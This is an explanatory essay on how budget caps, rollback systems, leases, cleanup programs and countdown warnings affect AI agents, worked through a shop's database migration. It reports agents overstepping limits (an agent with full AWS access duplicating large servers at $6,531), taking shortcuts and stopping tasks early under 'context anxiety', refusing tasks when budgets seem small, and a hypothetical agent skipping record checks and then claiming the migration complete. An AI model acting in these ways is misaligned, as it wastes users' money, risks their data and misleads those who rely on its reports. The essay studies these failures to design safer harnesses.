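| Copy the records | Delete the copies |
| Switch the application over | Copy any new changes back, then switch the application to the old database |
| Delete the old database | None |

The reverse order matters because later steps depend on earlier ones. If the agent deleted the copies before it switched the application back, customers would find an empty shop.

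Sagas are weaker than transactions in two ways. Other people can see the effects of each step before the saga finishes, so a customer may have used the new database by the time the agent abandons it. Compensation also doesn't erase what happened. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer still paid twice.

In the original proposal, the database system runs the compensating steps, and it keeps working after a transaction fails. An agent can't run them after a budget cap has forced a hard stop, so the harness or some other program has to do it, using a log of which steps took place.

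### Undo systems built for agents

Chang and Geng brought sagas to AI agents in *SagaLLM* (2025), which pairs each operation with a compensating one when it plans the task. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) argue that pairing operations in advance suits agents poorly, because agents often decide what to do as they go along. RAC instead logs each tool call before running it. If a call fails, RAC retries it, then looks for an alternative, and if neither works, undoes all the earlier calls in reverse order. Developers can list which tool undoes which; otherwise, RAC uses a model to choose.

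In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so the first two had to be cancelled. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, RAC succeeded in two of three attempts and SagaLLM in one. Agents without either system failed every time, even when their instructions told them to recover from failures. Using the stronger GPT-5.4 didn't make the undoing reliable, as every approach failed all three attempts. The numbers are too small to rank the systems, and Perera and colleagues had to modify SagaLLM because the published code didn't run properly for them.

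Another of their tests shows that an automatic undo system needs a cap too. The agent had to schedule jobs on machines that broke down permanently, so the right response was to give up and leave nothing behind. When the researchers removed the limits on tokens and planning rounds, their version of SagaLLM kept making new plans. It used five million tokens and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions before it gave up.

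RAC also has a serious gap. If it can't find a tool that undoes an action, it treats the action as having no side effects. It does this because many harmless actions, such as printing text to the screen, have no undo tool. But sending an email has none either, so RAC could report a clean rollback after the agent has emailed a customer.

Atomix holds emails until the rest of the work has succeeded. The developer labels each tool's effects as reversible or irreversible. Reversible actions, such as booking a hotel, run at once, and Atomix cancels them if the task fails. Irreversible ones, such as sending an email, wait in a queue, and Atomix notifies the agent that the email is queued. Mohammadi and colleagues tested this in 500 trials where a problem, such as a tool failure or a timeout, meant the email should not go out.

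| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensating actions after a failure | 400 |
| Restarting from a saved checkpoint | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email labelled wrongly | 300 |

Atomix also delivered all 500 emails in matching trials where nothing went wrong. Two other methods sent no wrong emails either, but needed more code for each tool. The last row of the table shows how much depends on the developer's labels.

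The researchers also gave an agent simulated customer-service tasks and made tool calls fail at random 30% of the time. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks (57%) without leaving duplicates or other leftovers. Restarting from a checkpoint did about as well, with 16 (53%), while the other methods completed 0% to 7%. So Atomix's advantage over checkpoints is in how it handles irreversible actions.

If a task sends two emails and the second fails, Atomix can't recall the first. It records which one went out and leaves any cleanup to a person. Any system that sits between an agent and ordinary outside services has the same limitation.

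Cordon applies the same approach to files. The agent works on a private copy, and Cordon applies its changes to the real files only after checking the whole task. It also holds outgoing messages until then. If the task ends early, Cordon discards the copy and the real files are unchanged. Chen and colleagues compared this with Git, the version-control tool that most programmers use, in 15 trials where a scripted agent made a mess and then had to continue. Cordon left nothing behind, and the work could continue in all 15 trials. Git's usual restore and reset commands left a median of 73 differences, mostly because they ignore files that Git isn't tracking, and the work could not continue in any trial. With Git's clean-up command added, the work could continue in 12 trials. The other three involved a task in which the agent had changed file permissions.

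Cordon can undo only what passes through it. If an agent uses a plugin that Cordon doesn't support, or if Cordon has already released a message, it can only keep a record for whoever has to fix the problem.

Most agent software has nothing like these systems. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents that run and remember over long periods, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. Reversing an effect in the outside world, such as a payment, was even rarer.

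### Frequent safe points and irreversible steps last

Since some steps can't be undone by any method, the order of the work matters. The agent should reach safe points often and leave irreversible steps until the end. *The Transactions Concept*, a set of notes on Gray's paper, gives a similar rule for databases: actions in the physical world that nobody can undo happen only after the transaction has committed. The shop's migration would then go as follows:

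1. Create the new server.
2. Copy each batch with a single command that copies the records, compares them with the originals and commits only if they match. Log each completed batch.
3. Stop accepting changes from customers for a few minutes, copy the records that have changed, and compare the two databases in full.
4. Switch the application over and accept changes again.
5. Tell the user that the move is complete and that the old database still exists.
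6. Delete the old database two weeks later, if the user agrees.

In the original plan, most turns ended partway through a batch. Now, if the agent is stopped between turns during the copying, the new database always contains only complete batches. If the comparison finds errors, the command discards the batch, so the agent can investigate without leaving a partial copy behind. The application no longer uses the new database while recent changes are missing from it, and the old database remains until after the full check.

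The new order of steps has drawbacks, since customers can't update their details for a few minutes and the shop pays for two databases for two weeks. Some risk also remains, because if the run stopped during step 3, the shop couldn't accept changes until someone noticed. The harness should therefore check the remaining budget before step 3 begins. If steps 3 and 4 normally take five turns and cost $1, and only $0.60 is left, the agent should stop before step 3, while customers can still use the old database as normal.

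## Orphaned cloud resources

An orphaned resource is something the agent created, such as a server, that continues to exist and cost money with nobody responsible for it. A run can leave one behind even if it stops with every file and record in order. When the migration stops after batch six, the shop's data is consistent, but the new server is still on. The shop keeps paying for this unused server until someone continues the migration or deletes the server.

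An orphaned resource usually just needs deleting, often with a single command, whereas after a half-finished operation someone has to work out what state the data is in. But nobody looks for the orphaned resource, because nothing appears broken.

### What an agent can leave behind

| Resource | Example from the migration | What continues after the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Server | The new database server | Rent |
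| Storage | A backup that the agent made before copying | A monthly charge, and a second copy of the customers' details |
| Temporary credential | A password created for the import | Access for anyone who gets hold of it |
| Open network rule | A firewall opening between the two databases | Outsiders can try to connect |
| Scheduled job | An hourly comparison of record counts | The job runs every hour, even if there is nothing left to compare |
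| Lock | A lock that keeps other programs from changing the tables | Other programs wait or fail |
| Subagent or background process | An import script | It uses memory and may still be changing data |

Some orphaned resources, such as access keys, cost nothing to keep but can lead to the largest bills if forgotten. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes a three-person agency that usually paid Amazon Web Services (AWS) $10 to $15 a month. Attackers took long-lived access keys from one of its servers and ran up $14,000 in AI model charges in a day. An agent that creates a key and hits its cap before deleting it creates the same kind of risk, although no agent had left the keys in this case.

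Some things that remain after a session ends are left there on purpose and aren't orphans. In Anthropic's coding agent, for example, sessions that a user starts from the overview screen keep running after the user closes that screen, so the user can return to them later.

### What a forgotten server costs

At $0.50 an hour, the shop's new server costs

$0.50 × 24 hours × 30 days = $360

over 30 days, which is 36 times the $10 cap. The rent alone passes $10 after 20 hours.

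The cap counts only model usage. Adding the rent to the harness's running total wouldn't help much, because the harness stops counting when the run ends and nearly all of the $360 comes afterwards. The rent keeps adding up until someone notices.

The provider's own alerts may be slow too. According to InfoQ, AWS budget alerts use billing data that can lag by up to 24 hours. The shop's server could therefore cost $12, more than the whole cap, before the first charge appears. AWS logs each new server within minutes, so an alert on creation works much sooner than an alert on spending.

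In May 2026, an operator gave an agent full access to an AWS account and told it to scan DN42, a network run by hobbyists. The agent decided it needed five large servers with 48 processor cores each, plus supporting services. It then repeatedly reapplied the template that created them, which duplicated the whole set. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the charge to $1,894. People in the DN42 community estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

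In Lan Tian's *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026), the agent had not hit a cap and was still running, so its servers weren't yet orphaned. But a token cap would not have deleted them. Lan Tian quotes the agent as saying that its AWS key would expire the following week. An expired key stops an agent from creating more servers, but the existing ones keep running, and the agent can no longer use that key to delete them.

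### Leftovers from cancelled requests

There seems to be no published count of how often capped agents abandon servers they rented themselves. The closest measurement concerns the sandboxes agents work in, isolated environments with their own files and programs. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the service Amazon uses to create sandboxes for training coding agents. The service runs on Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many machines. Each sandbox is a pod, the unit in which Kubernetes starts and stops programs.

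In a stress test before the fix, the training job created 13,516 pods. The software that managed them deleted 7,612, and the other 5,904 remained until the job shut down. At most 1,723 of those could still have been in use, so at least 4,181 were surplus.

The surplus sandboxes came from cancelled requests. The training software would request a sandbox, time out and send another request. If Kubernetes had already accepted the first request, it still created that sandbox after the software had cancelled the request. A time cap can leave an orphaned server in the same way if it cancels a request for one after the provider has accepted it.

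Amazon fixed this by tracking each request after the caller gives up. The service finishes creating the sandbox, then deletes it or keeps it for another task. In a later test with 300 requests, many cancelled at random moments, it left nothing behind. OpenSandbox, an open-source alternative, left sandboxes running after 191 of 215 cancelled requests. Yan and colleagues built one of the systems they compared and acknowledge that they tuned it more than the others. They also set OpenSandbox's sandboxes to expire after four hours instead of the default ten minutes.

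Leftover processes also accumulate on people's own computers. *The Subagent Resource Leak Problem* (2026) describes a report from a user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, who found 1,319 dead Codex processes and 1,537 orphaned helper processes, which together took up about 37 GB of the machine's 64 GB of memory. In *Possible memory leak with test command?*, on the support forum of Cursor, another coding tool, a reply describes the failure of the agent's background processes to shut down properly after a session as a known issue. These individual reports don't show how common the problem is, but *AgentRM* (She, 2026) also reports dead processes among the recurring complaints in over 40,000 bug reports and requests for six agent frameworks.

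### Leases

After a hard stop, the agent can't delete anything, so cleanup has to work without it. One way is to put resources on leases, so they expire unless the harness renews them.

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed the method for computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server. While a computer holds a lease on a file, the server won't let anyone change the file without that computer's approval. If the computer crashes and can't approve a change, the server waits until the lease expires and then makes the change. It doesn't need to find out whether the computer has crashed or lost its connection.

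The shop's harness could put the new server on a one-hour lease and renew it every ten minutes while the run is active. When the run hits its cap, the renewals stop, and within an hour the cloud provider or a separate program deletes the server. The most that the server can cost after the stop is

hourly price × length of the lease

or $0.50 here, compared with $360 for a month without a lease. Because the amount has an upper limit, the harness could even reserve it from the cap in advance.

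The holder can't rely on the full term. Gray and Cheriton subtract the time the lease takes to arrive and an allowance for differences between the two clocks:

usable term = max(0, granted term − delivery time − clock allowance)

If a 60-minute lease takes one minute to arrive and the clocks may differ by two minutes, the holder should count on only 57 minutes.

A shorter lease frees the resource sooner but needs more renewals. In Gray and Cheriton's file system, a ten-second lease cut the traffic for keeping copies up to date to 10% of its level without leases, and longer leases reduced it little further. A cloud server needs a much longer lease because the harness may miss a few renewals during a network failure. A computer that loses its lease on a file only has to check with the file server again, but if the shop loses its cloud server after batch six, the agent has to repeat copying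 that cost $8.40 in model usage.

A lease can also expire while the resource is still in use. If the harness renews a one-hour lease only between turns, the lease expires halfway through a two-hour import. A separate program could renew it during the import, but if that program keeps running after the agent stops, the lease never expires. Leases can also expire while a run is paused.

The worst time for the lease to expire is after the switchover, when the new server holds the shop's live data. If the agent hits its cap just after switching the application over, nobody renews the lease, and the shop loses its database an hour later. The agent should therefore make the server permanent before the switchover. If the run stops between those two steps, the shop pays for an unused server but loses no data.

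### Owner tags and automatic deletion

Another method is to label everything an agent creates and have a separate program delete whatever no longer has an owner. In the migration it could work like this:

1. The harness attaches the run's ID and the name of a responsible person to each resource when it creates the resource.
2. Every 15 minutes, the cleanup program lists the tagged resources and compares their IDs with the list of active runs.
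3. If a resource's run has ended, the program marks the resource as abandoned and notifies the person.
4. If nobody claims the resource within a day, the program deletes it.

The server would then cost about $12 after the stop, more than with a one-hour lease, but someone would have a chance to object.

The FinOps Foundation, an organisation for people who manage cloud spending, describes a similar script for abandoned storage volumes. It marks each volume with the date it was abandoned, which also lets staff track how much money is being wasted. The script covers every volume unless a team adds a tag to exclude it, so it catches volumes that people forgot about, but a team that forgets the tag may lose a volume it wanted. A script that covered only the volumes teams had chosen to include would miss the forgotten ones.

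Tags help only if the agent's resources have them. A harness can reduce this problem by adding the tags itself and refusing any request to create a resource without them. AWS CloudFormation creates a group of resources from a template and can delete them together. In a workshop on using agents with its cloud, AWS warns that the servers, database tables and functions participants create through the agent aren't in such a group and have to be deleted separately.

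The cleanup program can also delete something that belongs to someone else. Yan and colleagues tested a version of their software that responded to any error by deleting the pod with the requested name. In all 40 trials, the error occurred because another owner's pod already had that name, and the software deleted that pod. Their final version puts a unique identifier in each request and deletes a pod only if the identifier matches. It did not delete the other owner's pod in any trial.

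The list of active runs needs similar care. If a fault leaves it empty, every resource looks abandoned, and a program without the one-day wait would delete them all.

### Owner references in Kubernetes

In Kubernetes, a pod can have another object as its owner, and when someone deletes the owner, Kubernetes deletes the pod too. In Amazon's service, the pod that runs the training job owns each sandbox, so Kubernetes removes any remaining sandboxes after that pod is gone.

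Cleanup can be slow. In one incident, leftover pods stayed for about ten minutes after the job ended. More importantly, cleanup doesn't start while the owner still exists. The 5,904 leftover pods in the stress test piled up because the job that owned them was still running. If a harness runs many agents, each agent's resources should belong to an object that the harness deletes when that agent's run ends, not to the harness as a whole.

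Owner references also cover only what Kubernetes manages. If an agent in a pod uses a password to rent a server from an outside provider, deleting the pod has no effect on the server.

### Disposable sandboxes

If an agent does all its work in a sandbox, the harness can delete the sandbox after the run. This removes temporary files and stops running programs without anyone having to list them. This approach suits work that produces a file the harness can copy out first.

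Anything outside the sandbox remains, and even the sandbox may leave files behind. *ThunderAgent* (2026) found that systems for running agents kept the disk images (packaged copies of files and software) used to start each sandbox, so disk use grew steadily with the number of completed tasks until the disk was full.

Disposable servers can have the same problem. The Register's *One bad click sent AWS bill into the stratosphere* describes a software team that created up to a dozen temporary servers a day to build its code. A developer accidentally turned off the option that deleted each server's storage along with the server. After about ten years of predictable bills, the team had stopped checking them closely, so the storage piled up at great expense.

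### Interrupted Terraform runs

Many companies use HashiCorp's Terraform, a program that creates cloud resources, such as servers and networks, from a description of them. Terraform records what it has created in a state file, which it uses later to change or delete those resources. If it is stopped midway, it can leave the state file locked, a resource missing from the file, or both.

If the storage system holding its state file supports locking, Terraform locks the file while it works so that two runs can't change it at once. A run that can't get the lock doesn't continue, according to HashiCorp's *State Locking*. If Terraform is killed before it can release the lock, for instance because the machine it is running on is destroyed, the lock may stay in place. In HashiCorp's hosted version, a cancelled or failed run can also block new runs, according to HashiCorp's *How to unlock a workspace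 locked by a run*.

A leftover lock can also prevent the deletion of other orphaned resources. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Workflow to Unlock Development Cluster Terraform State* covers locks that stop the ministry's engineers from deleting a group of test machines. If the shop's agent had used Terraform, a program using Terraform might fail to delete the new server for the same reason, while the server kept costing $0.50 an hour.

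A person can remove the lock with the `force-unlock` command. But if the first run is still working, a second run may then change the state file at the same time and corrupt it. HashiCorp's *Recovering from State Disasters* therefore tells users to be completely certain what happened to the interrupted process before they remove the lock. A cleanup program shouldn't remove a lock just because it is old.

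Resources that Terraform created but didn't record are harder to find. In *When the Internet Dies During Terraform Apply*, Enoch describes losing the internet connection partway through a deployment. Terraform couldn't release the lock or upload the updated state, so some resources might exist without being in the shared state file. If Terraform has no record of the shop's new server, a command to delete everything in the state file will miss it, and another run may create a second server.

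In Enoch's case, Terraform saved a backup of the state on the local machine, which can help with the repair. But if an agent runs Terraform in a disposable sandbox, the harness may delete the backup along with the sandbox, so it should copy the file out first.

The cloud provider Crusoe explains in *How To Fix Hanging Terraform Operations* that a single interrupt signal lets Terraform try to exit cleanly and release its locks, while several in quick succession risk corrupting the state file. A harness enforcing a time cap should therefore send one signal and wait, even if the run goes a few minutes over.

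### Disabling cloud billing

A cloud account can have its own spending cutoff. Google Cloud's *Disable billing usage with notifications* shows how to set up a small program that disconnects a project (Google's unit for grouping resources) from its billing account if its costs exceed its budget. This shuts down every service in the project, including free ones, so it also stops orphaned resources that nobody has tagged or recorded.

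When a program disables billing at a budget limit, spending can still exceed the budget because cost data takes time to reach the program. Google Cloud therefore advises people with limited funds to set the budget below what they have. Disabling billing also shuts down databases that customers are using along with forgotten servers. One version of Google's sample code only simulates the shutdown until the developer changes a setting, and a comment in the code describes disabling billing as "a destructive action".

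Turning billing back on may not restore every resource. In *Billing restored but Compute Engine resources missing*, a 2025 post on Google's forum, Odunsi reported that a company's servers had disappeared after Google suspended its account for non-payment and the company then paid. According to the reply, some resources might be deleted during a suspension and might not be fully recoverable. Terra, a research platform that stores data with Google, similarly warns users that if they disable billing, they lose access to their stored data and Google may delete it at any time (Hajian, *How to disable billing in Terra*).

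Suppose the shop keeps both databases and its application in one project with a $100 monthly budget. If the forgotten server were the only charge, it would use up the budget in 200 hours, just over eight days. The cutoff would then shut down the application and the old database too. The shop would save the remaining $260 of the server's rent that month, but it would have to stop trading and might lose its customer records.

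If the agent had its own project for the new server, the cutoff would affect only that server. A cutoff during the copying is fairly safe because the old database still has every record. After the switchover, the new server holds the live data, so the shop should remove the automatic cutoff before then. Google Cloud suggests controlling individual resources as a milder alternative, which would let the shop switch off the new server and keep the rest running.

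## Soft warnings and what agents do with them

A soft warning tells the model how much budget is left while the agent can still change its plan, for example by finishing the current batch and not starting another. Logs, leases and cleanup programs, by contrast, limit the damage after an agent has stopped.

### Forms of warning

The simplest warning states the budget once, at the start of the task. The agent then has to track its own usage, which is difficult because a model doesn't automatically receive the usage figures that the harness records. Some harnesses let the agent look up its remaining budget, as in *Agent in a Bottle*, but this only helps if the agent checks.

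A running countdown shows the agent its remaining budget and updates after every step. Bernstein, an open-source program for running agents, starts each message to the model with a line showing the tokens, dollars and steps left. The example in Bernstein's *Task budgets countdown* shows an agent with 18,420 of its 64,000 tokens and $0.42 of its $1.50 left.

A threshold message appears only when spending passes a set point, such as 80% of the cap. It uses fewer tokens than a countdown and avoids repeated reminders of the limit while plenty of the budget is left. But the developer has to choose the point well. In the migration, a message at $9.60 would leave the agent two turns, too few to finish a batch it had just started.

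A warning is also more useful when it's given in units the agent can plan with. If the harness tells the shop's agent at $8 that it has used 80% of its budget, the agent has to work out what the other 20% will buy. If the warning is "Ten turns left" and a batch takes seven, the agent can see that it has room for one more batch. *context-awareness*, a plugin for Anthropic's coding agent, gives the model a percentage, the rate of use and a rough estimate of the remaining tool calls.

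The plugin's figures concern the context window, which is the most text a model can take in at once, including its own reply. Filling the window differs from hitting a spending cap because the harness can often summarise the earlier conversation and carry on. But the model receives much the same notice in both cases, so how it responds to one is some evidence of how it responds to the other. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the company's servers give some models a starting total, such as 200,000 tokens, and an update after each tool call, such as 35,000 used and 165,000 remaining. Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 receive these notices automatically, but Anthropic's newer models don't.

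### Warnings to the model and alerts to people

Users may see a budget warning that the model doesn't. Anthropic's coding agent shows the user how full the context window is, but according to the plugin's page, the model doesn't receive that figure and mostly has to guess from the length of the conversation. This fits what Anthropic says about its newer models, though not the older ones that receive automatic notices. *claude-agent 0.2.25*, the documentation for a third-party programming library, describes a status that changes from "Ok" to "Warning" as the window fills. The library reports this status to the developer's program, which must pass it on if the model is to act on it.

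A person who gets a warning can raise the cap, stop the run or decide that the task isn't worth more money, but may not see the alert for hours. The model gets a countdown immediately, but can only change how it uses the money, steps or time it has left.

According to Anthropic's *Models, usage, and limits in Claude Code*, users of the coding agent on an Enterprise plan see a message with the reset time when they reach their limit. Those who pay by the token get no warning or hard stop, and their bill keeps growing.

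### Anthropic's task budgets

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced a beta feature that gives the model a countdown for a whole task. Anthropic's *Task budgets* explains that the developer sets a total of at least 20,000 tokens, and the company's servers insert a marker into the conversation showing how many tokens remain. The feature works with most of Anthropic's recent models, but not in its coding agent or the agents it hosts.

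The countdown covers the model's reasoning, its tool calls, the results of those calls and its text. It counts each of these once, even though the harness sends the whole conversation again with every request. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that checks some code for security problems with a budget of 100,000 tokens:

| Request | New content | Tokens counted | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
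| 1 | Reasoning and a tool call | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| 2 | A 2,800-token tool result, then 4,000 tokens of reasoning and another tool call | 6,800 | 88,200 |
| 3 | A 1,200-token tool result, then a 6,000-token report | 7,200 | 81,000 |

The budget falls by 19,000 tokens. A cap on all input and output would count about 35,800 tokens, made up of roughly 20,800 of input across the three requests and 15,000 of output.

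The gap grows quickly in longer runs. Suppose that each of the migration's 50 turns adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation. The countdown falls by 100,000, but the old text that the harness resends adds up to

2,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 49) = 2,450,000 tokens

Even if the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for text it has already processed, this costs as much as 245,000 tokens of fresh input. The countdown is therefore a poor guide to dollar spending, and an agent could hit a $10 cap while the countdown still showed plenty of tokens.

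According to the June 2026 version of the documentation, the countdown is visible only to the model, so developers who want to track usage have to add up the tokens themselves. They can give the model a new figure for the tokens remaining, which is useful after their own software has shortened the conversation. But if they lower that figure on every request while still sending the full history, the countdown falls too fast and the model wraps up early.

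The budget also applies to everything the model does in response to one user message, not to a whole session. If the agent stops because the budget has run out and the user replies "Continue", a new budget begins. Anthropic notes in a later version of the page that, for now, the new countdown still subtracts any earlier history that remains in the conversation.

Anthropic calls the budget a soft hint. The model may run over it when stopping partway through an action would do more harm than finishing. This is sensible if the agent is one command away from completing a batch, but the model has to judge which actions are worth finishing, and a hard stop in the harness applies even then.

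For a firm limit, Anthropic recommends also setting a maximum length for each reply. That doesn't limit the total, because the agent can make any number of requests, so the shop would still need its $10 cap.

The June documentation warns that if the budget is too small, such as 20,000 tokens for a coding task that takes hours, the model may refuse the task, cut it down drastically or stop early with a partial result. Anthropic tells developers who see unexpected refusals to raise the budget before they change anything else. To set a budget, it suggests running typical tasks without one first, then starting with the amount that 99% of them stay within.

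A refusal can be a good outcome. The shop's agent needs $15.60 before it can switch the application over. If the $10 cap is final, an agent that refused at the start would save the shop most of the $10 and leave no half-filled database or forgotten server. But if the agent overestimated and the migration would have cost $8, the shop would lose a migration it could have afforded.

### The argument for warnings

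Anthropic intends the countdown to help the model end a task gracefully, for instance by summarising its findings as the budget runs down. Its documentation gives no figures on how often this happens. For a warning to improve the ending, four premises have to hold:

1. The model notices the warning.
2. It correctly estimates whether the remaining work fits in the remaining budget.
3. It changes its plan as a result.
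4. The new plan leaves things in a better state than the old one would have.

The harness can make sure that the warning reaches the model, but the agent may not act on it. In *Agent in a Bottle*, for example, some agents used up their budget even though their instructions had stated it. These runs don't show whether the agents overlooked the limit or misjudged how fast they were approaching it.

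### Estimating what a task still needs

A countdown gives the remaining budget but not the amount that the remaining work will use. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested whether models can estimate this. They used GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B in four environments:

- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets
- Search-R1, a set of questions that take several searches to answer
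- SWE-bench, a set of real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub
- a simulated warehouse, where the agent manages stock for 24 weeks within limits on money, time and space

The researchers recorded each agent working without a budget, making 128 recordings per model in each environment except SWE-bench, where they made 64. They then replayed each recording and, at every turn before the last, asked the same model how much more it would need. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible. Because the model made these estimates during the replay, they didn't add to what the original run used.

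All five models were too optimistic. In every environment, when a model's range missed the true figure, it was more often too low than too high. On tasks the agent went on to complete, the best result was Gemini's in the warehouse, where the range contained the true figure 50.2% of the time, and most results were far lower.

Models that were better at a task weren't much better at predicting its cost. On SWE-bench, Opus 4.7 solved 71.9% of the problems but its predicted ranges were right only 30.3% of the time, while GPT-5.2 solved 57.8% and was right 44.3% of the time. Across the models and environments, the correlation between success and the quality of the estimates was only about 0.35.

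The models were also slow to recognise failure. On runs that eventually failed, they still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That share fell sharply only in the last 20% of the budget, when an agent may have too little left to undo its work. The models' estimates didn't always improve as they saw more of the run. Gemini got better at judging whether a Sokoban puzzle was still solvable, but Qwen's judgements on SWE-bench were worse over the whole run than on the first turn.

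Even so, the verdicts were useful. Lin and colleagues calculated that if the harness had ended each run the first time the model declared the task impossible, the overall success rate would have fallen by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the model. The table shows how much stopping early would have saved on the failed runs, and how often the models wrongly declared the task impossible in runs that succeeded.

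| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | Wrong "impossible" verdicts on successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64.1% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 38.8% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.2% | 2.2% |

These savings are large even though the models usually detect failure late. This is probably partly because the rule acts on the first "impossible" verdict, whether or not the model would have reversed it on the next turn. Savings were also largest in the warehouse and on SWE-bench, and close to zero on Search-R1, where most runs ended within a few turns.

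Training can help with part of the problem. Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the puzzle game Sokoban. After training on worked examples, its accuracy at judging whether a puzzle was still solvable rose from 25.5% to about 90%. It was worse at predicting cost. The ranges it predicted originally contained the true figure 10.5% of the time, and further training by trial and error raised this to 47%. Training on very wide ranges raised it above 90%, but such ranges are too vague to plan with. Models trained on one task and tested on another kept only 17% to 36% of their score.

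A harness can sometimes make the estimate itself. In the warehouse, Lin and colleagues compared the models with a simple rule that projected spending from its average rate so far. The models usually predicted their use of space better, but the rule often predicted cost about as well. The rule would work well for the shop because every batch costs about the same. After batch one, a tenth of the records have moved and the agent has spent $3, leaving $7. The other nine batches will cost $12.60 at $1.40 each, so the harness could already warn the agent and the user that the job won't fit the budget.

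The study weakens the premise that agents estimate correctly, but it offers little evidence about the other premises. The agents worked without a budget, so the study tested their forecasts and not how they wind down. The researchers also asked for an estimate at every turn, whereas an agent in ordinary use may never make one. Several of the models tested now have successors.

### Context anxiety

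The clearest reports of agents changing their plans near a limit concern the context window. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes adapting the company's coding agent, Devin, to a new Anthropic model. When Sonnet 4.5 estimated that its context window was nearly full, it summarised its progress and moved more decisively to finish the task. It also took shortcuts and left tasks incomplete, even when it had plenty of room. Cognition called this behaviour "context anxiety".

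Sonnet 4.5 consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and gave precise but wrong figures. An agent that makes this mistake is likely to stop too soon. Supplying the real number may not be enough to prevent the mistake, because Sonnet 4.5 receives an update after each tool call. In *BAGEN*, models instead underestimated how many tokens the work would need, which is likely to make an agent run into the cap.

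The model also wrote more notes for itself near the end of the window. Such notes could preserve the shop's list of completed batches after a hard stop. But Cognition found that the notes sometimes left out important details of the task, and that the agent occasionally spent more tokens on summaries than on solving the problem. Performance fell when the company relied on these notes instead of its own system for summarising earlier work.

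Instructions at the start of the conversation didn't stop the model from wrapping up early, so Cognition repeated them at the end of the prompt. The company also had good results from turning on a context window of one million tokens but using only 200,000, so that the model appeared to have far more room than it would need.

That solution doesn't work for a cap that ends the run. If the shop told its agent that it had $50 when the harness would stop it at $10, the agent might work calmly through batch six, but it would have no reason to save its list or write to the user before the stop. Cognition could hide the real limit because its own software managed what happened when the agent reached it.

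Anthropic reported the same behaviour in its own tests. Summarising the earlier conversation wasn't enough to keep Sonnet 4.5 working well on long tasks, so Anthropic's engineers periodically started a fresh agent with a handover note from the previous one, which added cost and delay. Opus 4.5 largely didn't show the behaviour, and they ran it in one continuous session.

According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, this 2026 model can still trim its work or suggest a new session when a conversation gets very long. Anthropic says this is rare and that a visible countdown of remaining tokens most often triggers it. It recommends hiding the count where possible or, if the harness has to show it, telling the model that it has ample room and should carry on.

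Fable 5 also supports task budgets, which deliberately show it a countdown. The two pieces of advice are compatible because they serve different goals. A countdown does harm when the harness can extend the conversation and the developer wants the agent to keep going, whereas a developer with a fixed budget wants the agent to wrap up in time. But the model has to tell these situations apart, and a message that it has ample room would be false when a real cap is close.

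For later models, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* notes that the guides to Fable 5.1 and 5.2 cover finishing long tasks, and that the guide to Haiku 5.5 covers early stopping in long agent prompts. These entries don't link either problem to a countdown, so they aren't evidence that context anxiety has returned.

Cognition's and Anthropic's accounts support the premises that models notice limits and change their plans in response. Neither company published figures, but they worked on separate harnesses and described similar behaviour. Many of the changes they describe made the work worse, which is a reason to doubt the last premise.

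### Whether the new plan is better

Suppose the harness warns the shop's agent at $8, after 40 turns. The agent is four turns into batch five and has ten turns left. It could respond in at least three ways:

| Response | State when the run ends |
|---|---|
| Ignore the warning | Six complete batches, no turns left for a report |
| Finish batch five in three turns, then save the list of batches and write to the user | Five complete batches, an accurate report and a few turns unused |
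| Finish batch five, copy the other five batches without checking them, and switch the application over | All the records in the new database, but half of them never compared with the originals |

The argument for warnings relies on the second response. It completes less of the migration than ignoring the warning would, but someone can easily pick up the work. The third resembles the shortcuts that Cognition observed. If copying a batch without checking it takes one turn and the switchover takes two, this response fits exactly into the ten turns. It would look like the best result, especially if the agent then claimed that the move was complete, but it is the only one of the three that puts the shop's live data at risk.

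A score for completed work could therefore rank these responses in the wrong order. A fair test of warnings would give agents the same task and the same hard cap, with and without a countdown, and then inspect the files, databases and servers they left. Neither *BAGEN* nor the accounts from Cognition and Anthropic include such a comparison, so they don't show whether warnings usually lead agents to leave their work in a better state.

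The wording of the warning may affect how the agent responds. "Ten turns left" leaves the agent to decide what to do. "Ten turns left: finish this batch, start no others, keep checking the records, and tell the user which batches are complete" tells it not to skip the checks and doesn't depend on its estimate of the remaining work. But this is only an instruction, and the agent still has the tools to start batch six.

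## Wind-down before the hard limit

In a wind-down, once spending reaches a trigger set below the cap, the harness allows only actions that finish, undo or report work already started. With only a warning, the agent could still start another batch.

### The algorithm

The developer chooses the trigger and lists the closing actions in advance. The harness then works as follows:

1. After every turn, it compares spending with the trigger.
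2. At the trigger, it records which operation is open, such as batch six, and refuses to start any other. It also blocks new subagents and background jobs.
3. It tells the model how many turns are left and which closing actions it may take.
4. The agent finishes the open operation if the remaining turns allow it, and otherwise undoes it. The harness checks each tool call against the list before running it.
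5. When nothing is open, or only one turn is left, the harness forbids tool calls and asks for a report.
6. At the cap, it makes no further model call.

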